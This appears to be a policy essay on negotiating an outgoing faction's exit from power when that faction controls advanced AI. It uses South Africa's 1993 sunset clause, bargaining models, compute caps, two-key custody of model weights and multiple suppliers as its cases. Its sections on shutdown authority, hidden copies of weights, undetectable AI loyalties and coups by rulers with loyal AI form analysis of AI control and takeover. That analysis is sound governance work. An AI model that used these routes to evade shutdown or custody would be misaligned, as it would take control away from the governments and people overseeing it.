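In 1992 neither South Africa's white-minority National Party government nor the African National Congress (ANC) could defeat the other. Joe Slovo, chairman of the ANC-allied South African Communist Party, proposed compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years. He told The Independent that neither side had won the struggle for power, so neither would surrender at the negotiating table. He also wanted to honour existing contracts in the civil service, police and army, or compensate people who retired, as Dixon (1992) reports in *Winning democracy in South Africa*.

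According to We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause*, Slovo recognised that the ANC had no civil service of its own ready to take over. He thought a new government would do better to work with the old bureaucracy than to have it sabotage progress. A successor that took over a faction's data centres without engineers to run them would have a similar problem.

South Africa's 1993 interim constitution turned these ideas into law. Any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and any party with at least 20 could have ministers in proportion to its seats. These posts were to last five years. If the parties disagreed, the president decided which ministries each party received, but a party's leader chose which of its members would fill them.

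South Africa's interim constitution gave the National Party a voice in the cabinet but no veto. It called for a "consensus-seeking spirit" alongside effective government, but it did not require the cabinet to decide by consensus, as Albertus and Menaldo say it did. The party also lost control of the army. The new president became commander-in-chief, the armed forces had to follow the government's directions, and parliament approved the military budget every year.

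Soldiers, police officers and civil servants kept their jobs, subject to other laws, and the government could not cut their pensionable pay. The text gave this pay protection no end date, although people often call it part of the sunset clause. To guard against last-minute favours, the text also let ministers, for one year, ask a commission led by a judge to review promotions, contracts and benefits granted between April 1993 and September 1994. The commission could reverse any that were not justified. A successor to an AI faction would want a similar power over supply contracts and model updates from the faction's last months in office.

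The National Party won 82 seats in 1994, just enough to appoint a deputy president. Peace Accords Matrix's *Interim Constitution Accord* records that six of its members joined the cabinet, including the former president, F. W. de Klerk, as second deputy president. Peace Accords Matrix's *Executive Branch Reform* reports that the party announced its withdrawal after the assembly adopted a final constitution in May 1996 without permanent power-sharing. Transitional rules still allowed power-sharing in the cabinet until 1999, and the Inkatha Freedom Party stayed.

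Albertus and Menaldo quote the scholar Neville Alexander's later judgement that the economy, the courts and the senior civil service remained largely in the same hands after the compromise as under apartheid. But the old rulers did give up command of their army when they left power, even though it was far stronger than any force the ANC had.

### Acting before the date

South Africa was an easy test of expiry in one respect, because the expiring power was a share of cabinet posts, and a faction can't do much with a cabinet post to keep it. A faction due to lose control of an off switch or a data centre can use that control to fight for an extension.

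A faction that can see its power about to end may attempt a coup before it does, as in Myanmar. Suppose a privilege is worth 10 a year for five years, and a coup attempt is always worth 15 to the faction. With two years left, the remaining privilege is worth 20, so the faction doesn't attempt a coup. With one year left, it is worth only 10, which is less than the value of an attempt.

A pension worth more than 15 that continued after the date would remove the temptation. South Africa's protection of pay may have helped in this way, since it set no day in 1999 on which soldiers would lose their income. The successor could also reduce the control in steps, as long as the faction never lost more from a single step than it could gain by fighting.

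Both sides may also treat the date as the start of a new negotiation. Moorhouse warns that they might compete for a stronger position before then and undo the original deal. But he also sees why people accept temporary terms when they don't know what they are giving up. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

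*How to make the future better* recommends that new institutions for governing superintelligence projects be explicitly temporary and need reauthorisation after a set period. If an exit bargain worked this way, the faction's control would end unless the successor's legislature voted to renew it, so the faction would at least have the burden of winning a new agreement. The legislature would still have to enforce the expiry, and it might renew the privilege out of fear, especially if the faction's compute had grown faster than everyone else's.

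### Why an early bargain might suit both sides

Moorhouse's essay is mainly about bargains that people can make only while they don't know who will come out ahead. His central example is the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. He assumes that without a bargain, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take almost all future resources.

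The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources. At even odds, the expected utility of the gamble is

0.5 × log(10,000) + 0.5 × log(1) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2,

which is the same as the utility of a certain 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000, fifty times as much. Together the two sides need just over 200 units to prefer a deal, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over.

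| Stronger side's chance of winning | Units it needs to accept a deal | Units the weaker side needs | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

As one side pulls ahead, it demands more to give up its chance of winning, while the weaker side would already accept almost nothing. The stronger side no longer accepts an equal split once its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent.

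Waiting tends to reduce the gains from a deal, even if nobody knows which side will pull ahead. Suppose the odds are even today, and new information will move them to 90 per cent for one side or the other. The amount left to bargain over will then fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side is ahead. Moorhouse proves more generally that if both sides make the best use of the same information, they should expect the gains from a deal to shrink over time, whatever the odds are now.

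This result depends heavily on the logarithm. A leader who valued each extra unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units, so he would gain nothing by accepting an equal split instead. Rulers who want total victory, or can't bear to share power with an enemy, may be closer to that case. The example also leaves out the damage from fighting, which would make a deal more attractive to both sides.

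The two sides in an exit bargain are rarely evenly matched. The outgoing faction still governs but may be losing power, so the best time for a deal could be well before it has to leave. Its successor may also be able to offer courts and police to enforce the terms, whereas no higher authority can enforce a bargain between great powers. But a faction that expects those courts to turn against it will see little advantage in them.

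The benefits to everyone else differ too. Moorhouse thinks a future divided between two powers would be more diverse and less likely to fall under one autocrat, but dividing force within one country would give a private group power that voters could not take away. His general argument for such deals is that they help the parties and hurt nobody else, which may be false when a new government signs away part of its citizens' control over the state.

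### A cap on compute

A cap on computing power would let the faction run a business or defend itself against hacking without its AI systems outgrowing the state's. Inspectors would count its chips, and cloud companies would have to report any computing power it rented.

The two sides could fix either the number of chips the faction controls or its share of the total. If they fixed the number, growth elsewhere would quickly reduce the faction's share. This would work like a sunset clause without an end date, so the faction would have less reason to act at any particular moment. But it might refuse the term because it could see that its power would shrink.

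A fixed share is closer to Moorhouse's proposal that two powers grow in proportion, so that neither can get far enough ahead to overpower the other. He gives three conditions for this to last: each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single defection is decisive, and both sides are patient enough to value future cooperation.

The last two can be combined in a standard result from game theory. Let g be the one-off gain from breaking the agreement, c the yearly benefit of cooperation that the breaker would lose from the next year on, and δ the weight it puts on next year compared with this one. It keeps the agreement if

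g < δc / (1 − δ).

If c is 5 and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 45, so a gain of 30 is not tempting. If δ is 0.8, the right-hand side is 20, and the agreement fails. An elderly ruler, or one who expects the successor to cheat soon, may have a low δ. If a single surprise attack would leave the other side unable to retaliate, even a high δ does not prevent cheating, because the attacker has nothing to lose by ending cooperation.

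A coup can succeed within days, so the second condition is especially hard to meet inside one country. Moorhouse points out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited even defensive weapons, which kept both nuclear powers vulnerable to retaliation. A successor should reject that kind of equal balance and keep the power to disconnect the faction's data centres, without giving the faction the same power over the successor's.

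A cap can fail if some chips go undeclared, since verification is weakest for small hidden sites. It can also fail as software improves, because the same servers can run better models each year. The two sides might agree to revise the cap as models improve, but then they would be negotiating constantly.

Moorhouse suggests another limit, on how much people may sign away. Capping this at, say, 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim on future resources would limit the damage from a foolish deal. A transitional government could similarly cap the share of public compute it commits to the old rulers before voters have a say.

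### Two keys

Under shared custody, neither side could use certain powers over a system without the other. Britain and the United States similarly shared control of the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963. Using one required a British officer and an American officer to turn separate keys. For an AI system, the custodian could encrypt the weights and give each side part of the decryption key.

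This could protect a faction that fears its successor will turn its own surveillance system against it. But requiring joint consent for everything would let either side stop the hospitals by refusing to cooperate. The rules would have to depend on the action:

| Action | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Continue the agreed work | Nobody's |
| Shut the system down | The successor's alone |
| Retrain it or change whom it obeys | Both sides' |
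| Use it to investigate the faction | Both sides', or a court's |
| Copy the weights to another site | Both sides' |

The faction would then be unable to turn the system off, and the successor could leave the arrangement by turning it off and using another one. An urgent security repair would need an exception. For instance, the successor might make the repair alone if it notified the faction and the change lapsed after 30 days without joint approval.

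Someone has to guard the machines and keep the two keys separate. If that custodian answers to the successor, the faction has little more than a promise. Moorhouse thinks great powers might jointly build an enforcer run by AI systems that neither power could corrupt. He recognises the traditional objection that any enforcer strong enough to matter becomes a target for capture, but hopes that jointly designed AI could resist this. That is a lot to expect while auditors still struggle to detect AI systems' loyalties.

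In the discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm 2026), the commenter OscarD suggests that the United States and China build one superintelligence together, with some influence for each, because he worries that two separate systems would threaten each other. A jointly designed system might also reduce the danger of two armed camps inside one country, but it would require the most trust of any arrangement, and the two sides have very little.

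Shared custody works better for nuclear warheads than for model weights, because weights can be copied within minutes. If either side kept an earlier copy of the weights, the two keys would protect only the version in the vault. Shared custody is therefore more useful for controlling the state's own systems than for limiting what the faction could do elsewhere.

### More than one supplier

A successor could tolerate a faction's control of one model much more easily if no essential service depended on that model. The bargain could let the faction keep its company, contracts and customers, but require the state to have other suppliers for the treasury, hospitals and army. This would protect the faction's income while taking away its power to threaten a shutdown.

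The state needs spare capacity for this to work. If n equal suppliers share the work and any one may leave, the other n − 1 must be able to do all of it. The total capacity the state must pay for is

n / (n − 1)

times what it normally uses. With two suppliers, it needs twice the capacity. With three it needs 1.5 times as much, and with four about 1.33 times. Extra suppliers therefore make the insurance cheaper, although each has to be trained on the state's work and tested.

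The procurement office would have to enforce the rule, perhaps by switching off each supplier in turn for a day. Without such drills, ministries would probably come to rely on whichever model worked best. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours of its split with Anthropic but allowed six months to switch.

The suppliers may also be less independent than their separate contracts suggest. They might rent from the same cloud company, or the faction might secretly buy one of them. A rival's model trained on the answers of the faction's model might have picked up some of the same hidden behaviour. Having multiple suppliers also wouldn't stop the faction from using its own copy of the model to attack the state's computers, so this term works better against blackmail than against a coup.

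### Whether to grant any at all

Many people would reject any such terms because they think no outgoing faction should ever keep independent control of powerful AI. A grant may be impossible to reverse if the faction grows faster than the state. Inspectors can't prove that the faction has kept only what it declared, and with AI it may not need soldiers who could refuse its orders. Rewarding one faction would also teach future rulers to build AI systems loyal to themselves before they negotiate.

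South Africans had a similar argument in 1992. Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's National Working Committee, said the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre" if it accepted Slovo's proposals on the civil service and security forces. He argued that when democrats had treated repressive armies gently, the armies had always "taken courage from such leniency", as Dixon quotes him.

Slovo agreed that bringing opponents into government would not be enough to contain them. But he thought security for ordinary officials could separate them from the hard right and leave a counter-revolution with fewer supporters. He also pointed out that waiting for complete surrender was risky, because the ANC might be no stronger in two years and the economy was getting worse for most people.

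The best argument against flatly refusing reserved control is that some rulers will then not leave at all. Albertus and Menaldo estimate that the Libyan civil war caused 30,000 casualties before Gaddafi's death, and think that both he and the Western powers would have preferred a deal. Bashar al-Assad of Syria also rejected offers of asylum and fought on until 2024. Both cases show how much harm can follow when the sides fail to agree, though neither shows that letting a ruler keep part of his army would have brought peace.

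Suppose that refusing reserved control creates a 40 per cent chance of a war with a loss of 100, while granting it creates a 10 per cent chance of a later takeover with a loss of 300. The expected losses are 40 and 30, so granting it is better. If the takeover would be permanent and the loss 1,000, the expected loss from granting it is 100 and refusal is better. These figures are invented, but the two camps disagree largely about how much harm a takeover would do. Chile and Argentina eventually recovered from military rule, while people who oppose any grant fear that a country might never recover from a ruler with loyal AI systems.

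South Africa's transition offers evidence for both sides. Slovo was right that a compromise could get the old rulers out, but he had rejected permanent power-sharing from the start, and the final terms transferred command of the army. The National Party gave up control of a powerful state in return for temporary office, protected jobs and a constitution it had helped to write. A successor should therefore be slow to believe a faction that says it will leave only if it keeps control of its AI, especially if the claim comes from a company founder who could leave rich and free.

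Refusing an autocrat reserved control is harder when he already controls the machines that guard the capital. The new government then has no control to withhold and must decide whether to try to take control from him by force. It might accept a few months of shared custody while it brings other systems into service, and pay him for each unit he hands over. If he won't give up any units while he can still fight, it would be rash to expect him to do so later because an agreement requires it.
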